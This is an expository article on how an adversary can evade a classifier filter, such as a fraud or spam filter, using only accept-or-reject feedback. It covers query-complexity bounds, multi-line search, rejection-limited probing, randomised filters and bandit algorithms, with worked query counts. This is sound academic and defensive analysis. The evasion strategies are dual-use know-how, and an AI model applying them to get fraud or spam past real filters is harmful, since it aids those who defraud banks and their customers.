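# Black-box probing of classifiers through accept-or-reject feedback

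## What a prober learns from accept or reject

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and many organisations use one to decide what to let through. Banks screen payments for fraud, mail providers filter out spam, and social media sites check images before posting them. Someone who wants to get past a classifier can usually try more than once. In black-box probing, they submit inputs without being able to see how the classifier works, and use its responses to choose what to submit next. In the simplest case, the only response is accept or reject.

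Two bodies of theory are relevant to how fast an adversary ("the prober") can learn to get past a deployed classifier ("the filter") from accept-or-reject feedback alone. Query complexity is the study of how many questions a task requires, and Lowd and Meek applied it to classifier evasion in 2005. Bandit theory, which dates back to 1933 work on clinical trials, is the study of how to collect rewards from a set of options while still learning which ones are rewarding. The two measure speed in different units, so a result from one does not translate directly into the other.

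### The setting

Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, gives the example of a fraud filter that uses a single risk feature x, a number between 0 and 1, and accepts a transaction if x is below a threshold b. The prober does not know b, and each attempt is a query that returns one answer. Most filters compute a score from many features, so a prober may not know which changes lower the score, but the filter still compares a number with a threshold and returns only the decision.

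Accept-or-reject feedback is a narrow case of what security researchers mean by "black-box". In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the American standards institute, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries return, which may be labels or the model's confidence. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, divides black-box feedback into the label alone, the scores of the few most likely classes, and the scores of all classes.

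A prober who sees only labels can make progress without knowing it. Suppose the filter rejects at a score of 0.5 or above, and a change to the attempt lowers its score from 0.81 to 0.79. A prober who sees scores knows that the change helped and can make more changes like it, but one who sees only decisions gets two rejections and cannot tell the attempts apart. The usual way of estimating a slope is to nudge the input and watch the output, and *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) explains that this fails on labels because the output does not change. A white-box attacker can search on a private copy without sending the filter anything until the final attempt.

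More feedback cannot hurt a prober, who can ignore it, but it helps only if the prober's method exploits it. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong attack to use the top class's score and allowed it 100,000 queries per image, but an existing attack that used only the label mostly beat it.

### The one-bit limit

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so q answers can form at most 2^q different sequences. To tell N possibilities apart, the prober needs a different sequence for each, so 2^q must be at least N, and the worst case takes at least log2 N questions. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar bound for the average number of questions in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log2 N when all N possibilities are equally likely. Any strategy needs at least as many questions on average as the entropy, and some strategy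 needs at most one more than the entropy.

On a scale of 1,000 steps where higher steps are riskier, a prober who knows that the filter accepts step 1 can find the highest step it accepts in ten queries. A query at step 501 leaves 500 candidates whether the filter accepts or rejects it. The next query leaves 250, and the following ones leave 125, then at most 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. No method does appreciably better, since log2 1,000 is about 9.97. A scale of a million steps would take 20 queries. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) give the general count as log2(G/η) queries, rounded up, to shrink an initial gap G to a tolerance η, and no other method has a better worst case.

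An accept-or-reject answer gives the prober at most one bit of information on average, and only when acceptance and rejection are equally likely beforehand. If an attempt has a 1% chance of acceptance, the answer gives about 0.08 bits on average, because it is almost always the rejection the prober expected.

Halving also requires queries that split the remaining candidates. The example makes this easy because every answer on an ordered scale rules out a whole range. With a password, each query tests one candidate, and a rejection removes only that one. *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle* (Burin and Shayevitz, 2017) gives the average number of guesses as (N+1)/2 when all N candidates are equally likely. For 1,000 candidates, that is 500.5 guesses, compared with ten by halving. The difference comes from how the possibilities are arranged, since the answers are equally short in both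 cases.

Hwang and Seok (2026) show in *What Response Marginals Miss* how large the difference can be. They study a defender who searches a tampered classifier for the hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, a search with the same form as the prober's. They built two families of 24 possible classifiers. With the full class label as feedback, the best strategy needs four queries for one family and seven for the other. With only hit-or-miss feedback, both need 23, because each query then tests a single candidate. A real filter presumably lies between the ordered scale and the password. Attempts that resemble an accepted one often pass too, but the prober can't count on it.

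Some filters have a third outcome, such as referral to manual review, and which queries receive it affects what a prober learns. Gaikwad compares a filter that refers 30% of queries at random with one that refers the 30% closest to the threshold. Random referrals carry no information about the threshold, but referrals under the second rule show a prober that the threshold is near, which helps it choose later queries. With a single risk feature this makes little difference, because the prober can run a binary search using the accept and reject labels. In the worst cases with many features, learning the boundary to an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε queries under random referral and log(1/ε) under referral near the boundary. Referral near the boundary is still the better defence against an adversary who already knows the threshold and wants a confirmed acceptance just inside it.

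### Three goals

"Getting past the filter" can mean at least three things, and the speed depends on which.

The most modest goal is to get any attempt accepted. If each attempt passes independently with probability q, the first acceptance takes 1/q queries on average. At q = 0.02 the average is 50, but the chance of no acceptance in the first 50 queries is still about 36%. This goal is often trivial, because a fraudster can get an honest payment through a fraud filter but gains nothing from it. Researchers therefore limit how far the accepted attempt may depart from the intended one. In *GuidedRay* (2026), an attack on image classifiers that return only labels, the attacker succeeds by finding an altered image within a set distance of the original without exceeding a query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed.

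A more demanding prober looks for an accepted attempt whose evasion cost is close to the lowest possible, called the minimal adversarial cost. Nelson and colleagues define evasion cost as the distance from the attempt the adversary most wanted to make, with each feature weighted by how much changing it matters to the adversary. A spammer may not mind rewording a greeting but needs to keep the link. Query complexity measures how many queries this search takes. Nelson and colleagues stress that the prober does not need to map the whole filter. For the filters they study, reconstructing the boundary can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features, while finding an accepted attempt with near-minimal cost takes only polynomially many. A high query count for copying a filter therefore does not show that evading it is slow.

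Both goals change when rejections are expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the filter labels it as bad, whether or not it really is; a harmless photograph of a puppy counts if the filter rejects it. A flagged query can cost the prober an account. They write the total cost as

cost = (all queries × base price) + (flagged queries × extra price of a rejection)

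and compare the prober's problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which one can drop an egg without breaking it, given only a few eggs. Applied to the 1,000-step scale, the arithmetic of that puzzle gives the following.

| Rejections the prober can afford | Queries needed in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 8 or more | 10 |

A prober allowed only one rejection has to climb one step at a time. A prober allowed two can start with a jump of about 45 steps, make each later jump one step shorter, and after the first rejection go through the last gap one step at a time. Suppose each query adds 1 to a penalty and each rejection adds another 100. The penalty for this plan never exceeds 245. Halving uses the fewest queries, but its penalty is about 510 on average because about half its queries are rejected. A query budget can limit all queries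 or only rejected ones, and the best plan depends on which it limits.

The remaining goal is to get as many acceptances as possible over a run of attempts. A fraudster who makes a thousand attempts may care less about finding the ideal variant than about how many attempts go through. Here every query is also a real attempt, so the fraudster gives up some acceptances while learning.

### Bandits and regret

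Bandit theory addresses this last goal. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must choose where to put each coin. Each machine is an arm, and its payout on a given play is the reward. For a prober, an arm is one variant of an attempt, and the simplest reward is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Exploitation means playing the arm that has done best so far, and exploration means playing others in case one of them is better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) treats the balance between the two as the core of the problem.

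Regret measures what the learning costs. Let M be the acceptance rate of the best arm, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the acceptance rates of the arms that the prober chooses on the first attempt, the second and so on. After n attempts the cumulative regret is

R(n) = n × M − E[p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ]

where E denotes an average over the luck of the run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this version pseudo-regret, to distinguish it from a comparison with whichever arm happened to pay best in a particular run. An equivalent way to compute it is to take each inferior arm, multiply its shortfall against the best arm by the expected number of times the prober plays it, and add up the results. Suppose three variants pass 60%, 50% and 20% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts the prober uses the middle one 200 times and the worst one 50 times. The regret is 0.1 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 40 acceptances, out of the 600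 that the best variant would have earned on average. UCB1 and Thompson sampling are two standard algorithms for keeping this number small.

The formula assumes constant acceptance rates and matters only if acceptance is partly random. Nelson and colleagues assume a deterministic filter, which always returns the same result for the same attempt. Suppose a prober has ten exact attempts, at least one of which passes such a filter. The prober could try each in turn and repeat the first one accepted, with at most nine rejections. Bandit theory becomes useful when an arm is a type of attempt whose other details vary, so that the same type can pass one time and fail the next.

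Low regret is also weak evidence that the prober has identified the best arm. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the smaller the upper bound on a strategy's cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound on its error when it must finally name one arm. A prober who mostly repeats what has worked collects acceptances but learns little about the alternatives. Someone testing variants for later use, with nothing at stake in the meantime, should explore much more evenly.

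### Kinds of evidence

Theorists can prove limits that no prober could beat, or results that some prober could achieve, for a filter that meets stated assumptions. These assumptions often favor either the prober or the filter. Nelson and colleagues assume the adversary can query any combination of features, but they acknowledge that this may not hold in every real setting. For example, a fraudster cannot give a new account a ten-year history.

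Experiments on models replace the assumed filter with a trained one and count the queries that an actual attack uses. They are weakest when they compare attacks. Suya and colleagues found that researchers had credited some newer attacks with beating older ones after giving the newer attacks more prior knowledge. In one case, the claim no longer held once the older attack had the same knowledge. Most of this work also concerns images, where an attacker can alter every pixel freely.

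Laboratory studies can score human learners on the same scale as algorithms. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) uses regret to measure how well a decision maker chooses among arms with fixed reward distributions. Such studies can show how far human choices fall short of a good algorithm's, but a participant choosing among a few arms does not risk losing an account, as a prober might.

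Simulated fraud is closer to the application. The experimenter knows which transactions are fraudulent and can rerun the same simulation against different filters, though the customers and fraudsters behave only as realistically as the simulation allows. Records of filters in service involve real adversaries and consequences, but they have large gaps. Ten rejected payments in a bank's log may come from one prober or from ten legitimate customers, and a fraud that the filter accepted and nobody reported looks like an ordinary sale.

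## How many queries a fixed filter withstands in theory

Early work on classifier evasion assumed that the adversary knew the classifier perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) instead let the adversary query the classifier, and asked how many queries it would need. The adversary starts with one accepted attempt and one rejected attempt, and can submit any other attempt. The benchmark is the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), the smallest distance from the adversary's ideal attempt to one that the classifier accepts.

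Lowd and Meek count a family of filters as easy to evade if some method always finds an accepted attempt whose distance from the attacker's ideal attempt is the smallest possible, or within a constant factor of it. The number of queries the method uses must grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Some families fail this test. One consists of filters with n yes-or-no features that accept exactly two combinations of them. The prober knows one accepted combination but would prefer the other. The filter rejects every new query until the prober happens to try the preferred combination, and there are 2^n combinations, more than a billion if n is 30. No useful filter accepts so little, but the example shows that a guarantee has to rest on some assumption about the shape of the accepted region.

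### Linear filters

Lowd and Meek mainly study linear filters, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and reject the attempt if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters worked this way. Lowd and Meek's method recovers the weights and then uses them to compute the best evasion.

The prober first turns the rejected example into the accepted one, one feature at a time. The feature whose change flips the answer must have a nonzero weight. A binary search over that feature's value finds an attempt almost exactly on the threshold. The prober then moves the same feature by one unit, which puts the attempt a known distance from the threshold. From there, the prober changes each of the other features separately until the answer flips again. The larger a feature's weight, the smaller the change needed, so the size of the change gives its weight relative to the first feature's.

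Once the prober knows the weights, the best evasion changes a single feature. If one feature lowers the score by 3 points per unit of cost and another by 2, any reduction from the second could be had at lower cost from the first. The whole procedure uses polynomially many queries and finds an evasion whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), for any ε the prober chooses.

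Yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a given word, are harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even determining whether a feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. When all changes count equally, the prober can still get within twice the MAC. The prober starts from the accepted example and repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result.

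A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek ran this method against two simulated spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median run needed between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and on how many words the prober could change. The disguised messages had a median cost at most 17% above the optimum. These figures exclude runs in which the prober never found a first feature that flipped the answer, which made up 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. The method was designed for simple proofs rather than few queries, and Lowd and Meek expected that knowledge of spam would reduce the count significantly.

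### Evasion without the boundary

Nelson and colleagues extended the theory from linear filters to any filter whose accepted region or rejected region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as with a ball or a cube but not a ring. Both regions of a linear filter are convex. An anomaly detector that accepts whatever lies within a set distance of normal behaviour has a convex accepted region, and a filter that rejects whatever lies close to one known type of fraud has a convex rejected region.

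The prober seeks an accepted attempt with a cost of at most (1 + ε) × MAC. If the MAC is 50 and ε is 0.1, any accepted attempt with a cost of 55 or less qualifies.

With this target, the prober can leave most of the boundary unexplored. After any number of queries, many different filters remain consistent with the answers. Copying the filter requires querying until the remaining candidates classify almost all inputs the same way, but evading it requires only one attempt that is near-minimal for all of them. If the prober knows that an attempt at cost 55 passes and that nothing below 50 does, it can stop, even though the remaining candidates may classify attempts at cost 200 completely differently.

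### Multi-line search

The search keeps an upper and a lower bound on the MAC. The upper bound is the lowest cost of any attempt accepted so far, and the lower bound is a cost below which the filter rejects everything. To narrow the gap, the prober picks a cost C between the two and checks whether the filter accepts any attempt that costs C or less. Infinitely many attempts cost C or less, but if the rejected region is convex, a small number of queries can settle the question.

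This works for a weighted l1 cost, which adds up the changes to the D features, each multiplied by its own weight:

cost = c₁ × |change in feature 1| + … + c_D × |change in feature D|

With two features, the attempts that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal attempt. At each corner, only one feature differs from the ideal attempt, raised or lowered until the cost reaches C. With D features there are 2D corners.

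Suppose both features cost 1 per unit, and the filter rejects an attempt that changes the first feature by 5 and another that changes the second by 5. An attempt that changes the first by 3 and the second by 2 also costs 5, and it lies on the straight line between those two corners. The rejected region is convex, so the filter must reject this attempt too. Nelson and colleagues prove that the same argument works for any mixture of changes and any number of features. If the filter rejects all 2D corners, two for each of the D features, it rejects everything at cost C or less, and C becomes the new lower bound. If it accepts a corner, C becomes the new upper bound and that corner is the best attempt so far.

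Because the tolerance is a ratio, the prober does better to halve on a logarithmic scale. With bounds of 1 and 100 the next cost to test is 10, the geometric mean, rather than 50.5. Whatever the answer, the ratio between the bounds falls from 100 to 10. The following rounds reduce it to 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15 and 1.07, so six rounds are enough for a tolerance of 10%. In general the number of rounds, rounded up, is

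L = log2( log G / log(1 + ε) )

where G is the starting ratio. With 20 features, each round tests at most 40 corners, and the search takes at most 40 × 6 = 240 queries.

The prober often needs fewer queries, because it can end a round at the first acceptance. It can also drop every direction in which the filter rejected a corner at the same cost as the accepted attempt. Because the rejected region is convex, the filter also rejects everything between that corner and the ideal attempt, so it would accept nothing in that direction at a lower cost. For a linear filter, the two starting examples can rule out up to half the directions in advance, which would lower the limit in this example to 120.

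Testing every corner after each halving still wastes queries when many rounds end in rejections. In the K-step variant, the prober picks one direction, halves K times along it alone, and only then tests the other directions at the resulting lower bound. If the filter rejects them all, the prober has needed only one sweep for K halvings. If it accepts one, the prober can permanently drop at least one direction. Nelson and colleagues set K to the square root of L, rounded up, and prove that the search takes at most L + (2K + 1) × 2D queries. For the example, this limit is 286, which is worse than 240. The variant helps only when the prober wants a tighter tolerance.

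| Tolerance | Rounds (L) | Multi-line search, at most | K-step variant, at most | Any method, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6 | 240 | 286 | 20 |
| 1% | 9 | 360 | 289 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 16 | 640 | 376 | 20 |

The last column comes from a lower bound by Nelson and colleagues, who prove that for filters with a convex rejected region, no method can guarantee a near-minimal attempt with fewer than max(D, L) queries. The bound includes L because no method beats repeated halving in the worst case. It includes D because a small number of rejected points always lie on a flat surface, just as two points in a plane lie on a line. The filter may reject a large ball around the ideal attempt, or it may reject little more than that flat surface and accept attempts close to the ideal on either side. The answers fit both cases, and no single attempt is near-minimal in both.

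For the 10% tolerance, the best possible guarantee lies between 20 and 240 queries. *Classifier Evasion* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues) lists closing this gap as an open problem. The gap hardly matters to a defender, since even 240 queries is few for a filter that handles thousands of attempts a day.

The result is much weaker when the accepted region is the convex one, as it is for many anomaly detectors. The accepted region may then touch the diamond in the middle of a face and miss every corner. Nelson and colleagues instead use a random walk to sample points inside the accepted region, so that the prober can repeatedly cut away the part that requires larger changes to its input. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows as D^5, which is 3.2 million for 20 features. This is the best method they know of, but it doesn't prove that the prober needs that many queries.

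### When spreading changes is cheap

An l1 cost is the same for ten small changes as for one change ten times the size. An l2 cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal attempt, so it is lower when the same total change is spread over more features. Changing 20 features by one unit each has a cost of 20 under l1 but only √20, or about 4.5, under l2. Under l2, the accepted attempt with the lowest cost may therefore lie in any direction, and testing the corners reveals little about it.

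Attempts with the same l2 cost form a sphere. Nelson and colleagues show that each rejection covers only a cap of this sphere. For a tolerance of 10%, the cap extends about 25 degrees from the rejected point. If the caps leave any part of the sphere uncovered, some filter consistent with all the answers accepts an attempt there so cheap that the prober's best attempt costs more than 1.1 times as much. The prober therefore has to cover the whole sphere, and the number of caps this takes grows exponentially with the number of features. The minimum number of queries is

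( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2)

At a tolerance of 10%, this is about 1,100 queries for 10 features and 7 million for 20.

A defender should not take too much comfort from these numbers. The minimum number of queries falls quickly as the prober accepts a less exact result. For 20 features and a tolerance of 50%, it is about 200, though this is a lower bound and the true requirement may be higher. The ordinary corner search also works under l2 as a rough method, and with 20 features it finds an attempt whose change is at most about 4.5 times the smallest possible. The exponential bound applies to the hardest filter to probe among those with a convex rejected region. Against a linear filter, the prober can estimate the weights as Lowd and Meek do and then calculate the smallest change under l2 without further search.

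With only 20 features, the distinction between polynomial and exponential is not very informative either. The polynomial D^5 is 3.2 million queries and the exponential bound is 7 million, both too many for someone who has to pay for each attempt.

### When rejections are scarce

These counts give acceptances and rejections the same weight. In multi-line search, though, the prober raises the lower bound by collecting rejections, 40 for each increase in the example. If the MAC is close to the upper bound, all 240 queries may be rejections.

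The lower bound also becomes more restrictive, because the argument about flat surfaces depends only on the rejected points and holds however many accepted queries the prober makes. A prober with 20 features who is limited to fewer than 20 rejections therefore cannot guarantee a near-minimal attempt.

For a single feature, the egg-dropping puzzle gives the exact price of avoiding rejections. Suppose the prober makes q queries and can afford k rejections. Each possible threshold has to produce a different sequence of answers, and only sequences with k rejections or fewer are available. The number of thresholds that the prober can tell apart is therefore at most

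C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, k)

where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the q answers are rejections. The prober can reach this limit by placing each query so that, after a rejection, the candidates that remain are exactly as many as the remaining queries and rejections can handle. With k = 2, the sum is 991 for 44 queries and 1,036 for 45, which is why a scale of 1,000 steps takes 45 queries.

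Greater precision also takes more queries, especially when the prober can risk only a few rejections. On a scale of a million steps instead of 1,000, halving takes 20 queries instead of 10. A prober who can risk three rejections needs 182 instead of 19, and one who can risk two needs 1,414 instead of 45. A defender who penalizes rejections, for example by closing accounts, therefore gains most against a prober who needs to get very close to the threshold, since one who accepts a rough answer can use a coarser scale.

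### Where the assumptions fail

Nelson and colleagues assume that the prober can query any combination of features and knows which features the filter uses. In practice, the prober has to submit an actual email, payment or file, and has to work out which one would produce the desired features. Corner queries are particularly hard to construct because each changes one feature and leaves all the others the same. A fraudster who halves the amount of a payment also halves its ratio to the customer's usual spending, so if the filter uses both features, a corner that changes only one of them may not correspond to any possible payment. The proof requires an answer for every corner, so the guarantee no longer holds if some corners can't be queried.

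Features that the prober cannot change shorten the search, because the prober leaves those directions out. Features that the prober can change without penalty are harder to handle, because an evasion with no penalty could lie arbitrarily far away along them, and no finite search can rule that out.

A prober can often evade a filter without knowing all of its features. In Lowd and Meek's simulations, once probers had found a first feature that mattered, they could change at most 23,000 of almost 290,000 features, and in some runs only 1,000. Most runs still found a way past the filter that needed few changes.

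Convexity is the assumption whose failure is most likely to help the filter. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees can produce accepted regions of almost any shape, including separate pockets. Nelson and colleagues think a general guarantee is probably impossible for such filters, because a pocket could lie arbitrarily close to the ideal attempt without any query revealing it. But this protects the filter only against the evasions closest to the ideal attempt, and a prober who finds an acceptable attempt elsewhere does not need the pocket.

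An irregular boundary can also set a lower bound on the number of queries needed. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its boundary depends on the details of the training data. On one simple two-dimensional problem, evading such a classifier takes a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. By contrast, the known lower bound for one type of neural network, on a standard test problem with two concentric spheres, grows only with the number of features.

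The theory also assumes that the filter is fixed and deterministic. If the filter retrains on the queries it receives, the problem becomes a repeated game and needs a different kind of analysis. Extending the existing analysis to a randomized filter is easier.

### Randomised filters

If a filter can give different answers to the same query, the prober learns less from a single answer. Nelson and colleagues posed as an open problem whether such randomised filters are provably harder to evade.

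Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a deterministic filter from examples, an adversary who collects enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a copy. The copy only has to be right about nearly all ordinary inputs, so this does not contradict the result that copying a convex region can take exponentially many queries. The copy may still be wrong close to the boundary, where a prober looking for a near-minimal attempt would use it.

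They then let the defender train several filters and choose one at random for each input. With two filters that disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs, and a probability p of using the first, the adversary's best copy has an error of

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

The best copy's error is largest when a fair coin chooses between the two filters, and it then equals Δ/2, half the rate at which they disagree. If the filters disagree on 10% of inputs, the best copy is wrong 5% of the time. Good filters rarely disagree, which limits how much the defender can gain. Two filters that each misclassify 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4%, which limits the adversary's error to 2%. In Vorobeychik and Li's spam experiments, randomising made the filter harder to copy, but the advantage faded as they trained the two filters on more data and the filters became more alike.

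The benefit against an attack is also small in their model. An adversary crafts an attempt to pass one of the two filters, and it passes the other with probability 1 − Δ. If the defender chooses between the filters with a fair coin, the attempt gets through with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 95% if Δ is 10%. This probably understates the benefit, because it assumes that the filters disagree about a crafted attempt no more often than about an ordinary one. An attempt that barely passes one filter seems more likely than most to fail the other.

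Their advice to the defender depends on the attack. Against an adversary who crafts a specific attempt, the defender should use the two filters equally often, even if one is more accurate. Against broad attacks that do not single out particular inputs, the defender should usually use only the more accurate filter.

Multi-line search allows a rough estimate of the number of queries, which nothing above provides. Suppose a fair coin decides, separately for each query, which of two filters answers it, and both filters have convex rejected regions. The attempts that both filters reject form the overlap of these regions, which is also convex. The prober can therefore run the usual search for the attempt that at least one filter accepts and that differs least from the one the prober originally wanted to send. That attempt will pass at least half the time.

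A single rejection is no longer conclusive, so the prober has to repeat the query. An attempt with a 50% chance of passing fails 15 times in a row about once in 33,000 trials. If the prober submits each corner up to 15 times, the chance of a mistake anywhere among 240 corners is below 1%. The limit rises by a constant factor of 15, from 240 queries to 3,600. This is a substantial increase, particularly as most of the additional queries are rejections, but it is not exponential.

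A defender could prevent this averaging by choosing the filter once for each account. Each account would then face a single deterministic filter, so the limit of 240 would apply again, although an attempt found through one account might fail from another. Randomisation offers more protection against a prober who needs an attempt that passes every time. Such an attempt must pass both filters, and the region that at least one of them rejects need not be convex, so multi-line search no longer guarantees a near-minimal result.

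## What UCB and Thompson sampling imply for the speed of evasion

A prober can use UCB1 or Thompson sampling to collect acceptances when each arm is a variant that the classifier may accept on one try and reject on the next. An example shows how much the two algorithms' guarantees imply about the speed of evasion.

Suppose a prober has ten variants and 1,000 attempts. The filter accepts one variant 30% of the time and each of the other nine 5% of the time. These rates stay fixed, but the prober doesn't know them. Always using the best variant would bring 300 acceptances on average, while choosing at random each time would bring 75, because the average acceptance rate across the variants is 7.5%.

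### UCB1

The letters UCB stand for "upper confidence bound". A prober who follows UCB1 tries every variant once and from then on uses whichever has the highest index. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, writes the index as

index = acceptance rate so far + √(2 ln t / s)

where t is the number of attempts so far, s is the number made with this variant, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the prober uses the variant more.

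For example, after 100 attempts, one variant might have passed 6 times out of 20 and another once out of 10. The first has an index of 0.30 + 0.68 = 0.98 and the second has 0.10 + 0.96 = 1.06, so the prober tries the second again despite its worse record. Early in a run, the indices often exceed 1, the highest possible acceptance rate, so the prober spreads attempts widely.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved a limit on how much this exploration can waste. If a variant's acceptance rate is Δ below the best one's, then in n attempts the prober uses it on average at most

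8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

times. The bound holds for every n, where earlier results had held only as n grew without limit. In the example Δ is 0.25, and the main term comes to about 880 tries of each poor variant. For nine poor variants that is nearly 8,000 tries out of a budget of 1,000, so the bound is true but useless. It stays above the total number of attempts until roughly 10,700. Only after about 12,100 attempts does it guarantee that UCB1 does better than choosing at random.

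A prober can make progress well before 10,700 attempts, because the bound is only an upper limit on waste and actual waste can be far lower. As a rough estimate that ignores luck, all ten indices are equal after 1,000 attempts if the prober has tried each poor variant about 70 times and the best one about 370 times. That gives around 140 acceptances, nearly twice as many as random choice would give but less than half as many as using only the best variant.

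Part of the looseness comes from the exploration bonus, which is large enough for any rewards between 0 and 1. Accept-or-reject answers vary most when the acceptance rate is 50%, and at 5% their variance is about a fifth as large. Auer and colleagues also tested a version of UCB1 that estimates the variance from the observed rewards. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, though they could not prove a bound for it. Every arm in those experiments gave a reward at least 45% of the time, so the results are weak evidence about filters that reject almost everything.

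### The Lai–Robbins bound

There is also a limit in the other direction. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any method with consistently low regret must keep returning to the poor variants. Let p be a poor variant's acceptance rate and q the best one's. As n grows, the number of tries of the poor variant must be at least about ln n / K(p, q), where

K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

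This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly answers at rate p can be told apart from answers at rate q. In the example it is 0.20, so each poor variant needs about 34 tries, or about 310 for all nine.

In a run of 1,000 attempts, 34 tries are enough to set aside a variant with a 5% acceptance rate. It will pass about twice in those tries, and the chance that a 30% variant would do so badly is on the order of one in 1,000. In a longer run, wrongly discarding the best variant would waste more attempts, so the prober needs stronger evidence. The number of tries needed grows only with the logarithm of n, so the wasted share of attempts falls quickly as the run gets longer.

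| Attempts | Tries of poor variants at the Lai–Robbins rate | Share of all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 310 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 413 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 517 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 620 | 0.06% |

These figures depend heavily on the gap between the best variant's pass rate and the others'. If the best variant passed 10% of the time instead of 30%, the logarithmic rate would imply about 410 tries of each poor variant, or 3,700 in total, which is more than a prober with 1,000 attempts could make.

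The Lai and Robbins bound covers only methods that do well whatever the acceptance rates are. It excludes a prober who guesses the best variant at the start and never tries another. Such a prober wastes no attempts if the guess is right but does very badly if it is wrong. The bound is also asymptotic, so 310 is not a minimum for a run of exactly 1,000 attempts.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling comes from the 1933 work on clinical trials and uses random draws instead of an exploration bonus. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) describes the version for yes-or-no rewards. The prober's belief about each variant's acceptance rate is a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Before any attempts, all rates are equally likely. After S acceptances and F rejections, the belief is Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which has a mean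 of (S + 1)/(S + F + 2). At each step, the prober draws one random rate from each variant's distribution, tries the variant with the highest draw, and adds the result to that variant's counts.

Exploration then fades without an explicit rule. An untried variant has a 70% chance of drawing a rate above 0.30. That chance falls to 49% after one rejection, 12% after five in a row, and 2% after ten. A variant that the filter keeps rejecting is never ruled out, but it soon gets very few tries.

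Agrawal and Goyal gave the first proof that the regret of this method grows only logarithmically. With many arms their bound is proportional to

(sum of 1/Δ² over the poor variants)² × ln n

which in the example is about 143,000 before multiplying by a constant. A prober cannot lose more than 250 acceptances in 1,000 attempts, so this bound is even less informative than UCB1's. Agrawal and Goyal acknowledge that its dependence on the gaps is worse.

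A year later, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling* that the algorithm's regret matches the Lai–Robbins rate in the long run, so no method covered by that bound has a better leading term. Their result also holds for finite n, but with additional constants and a main term larger than the Lai–Robbins rate by a factor of 1 + ε. For ε = 0.1, one constant alone allows about 49,000 more tries of each poor variant. A larger ε shrinks this constant but increases the main term, and no choice of ε gives a useful limit at 1,000 attempts in the ten-variant example.

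Simulations are more informative here than the proofs. Kaufmann and colleagues tested several algorithms on a problem with ten arms that paid out between 1% and 10% of the time. Each run lasted 20,000 attempts, and they repeated it 50,000 times. Thompson sampling had the lowest average regret of the algorithms they displayed. Some of the averages fell below the Lai–Robbins line, which can happen because the line is only a long-run limit. The low success rates make this test more relevant to a strict filter than the experiments with UCB1, although the simulated rates never change.

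### Short runs

The logarithmic curve describes only the last part of a run. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, divide a run into three phases. At first the prober uses all variants about equally, and regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Then differences between the variants start to show. In the final phase the prober knows the rates well and mostly confirms the ranking, and regret grows logarithmically. Garivier and colleagues note that many applications, especially those with many arms, may never reach this phase.

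They illustrate this with Thompson sampling on six arms that pay out between 0.5% and 5% of the time. Regret grows almost linearly at first and stays far below the asymptotic "lower bound" unless the run is extremely long. They also prove that any method that uses the best arm at least as often as random choice would must have an initial linear phase. Their formula implies that such a method must give the arm with a 4% rate at least half of an equal share throughout the first 110 or so attempts. The formula gives no guarantee in the ten-variant example, because 5% and 30% are much easier to tell apart.

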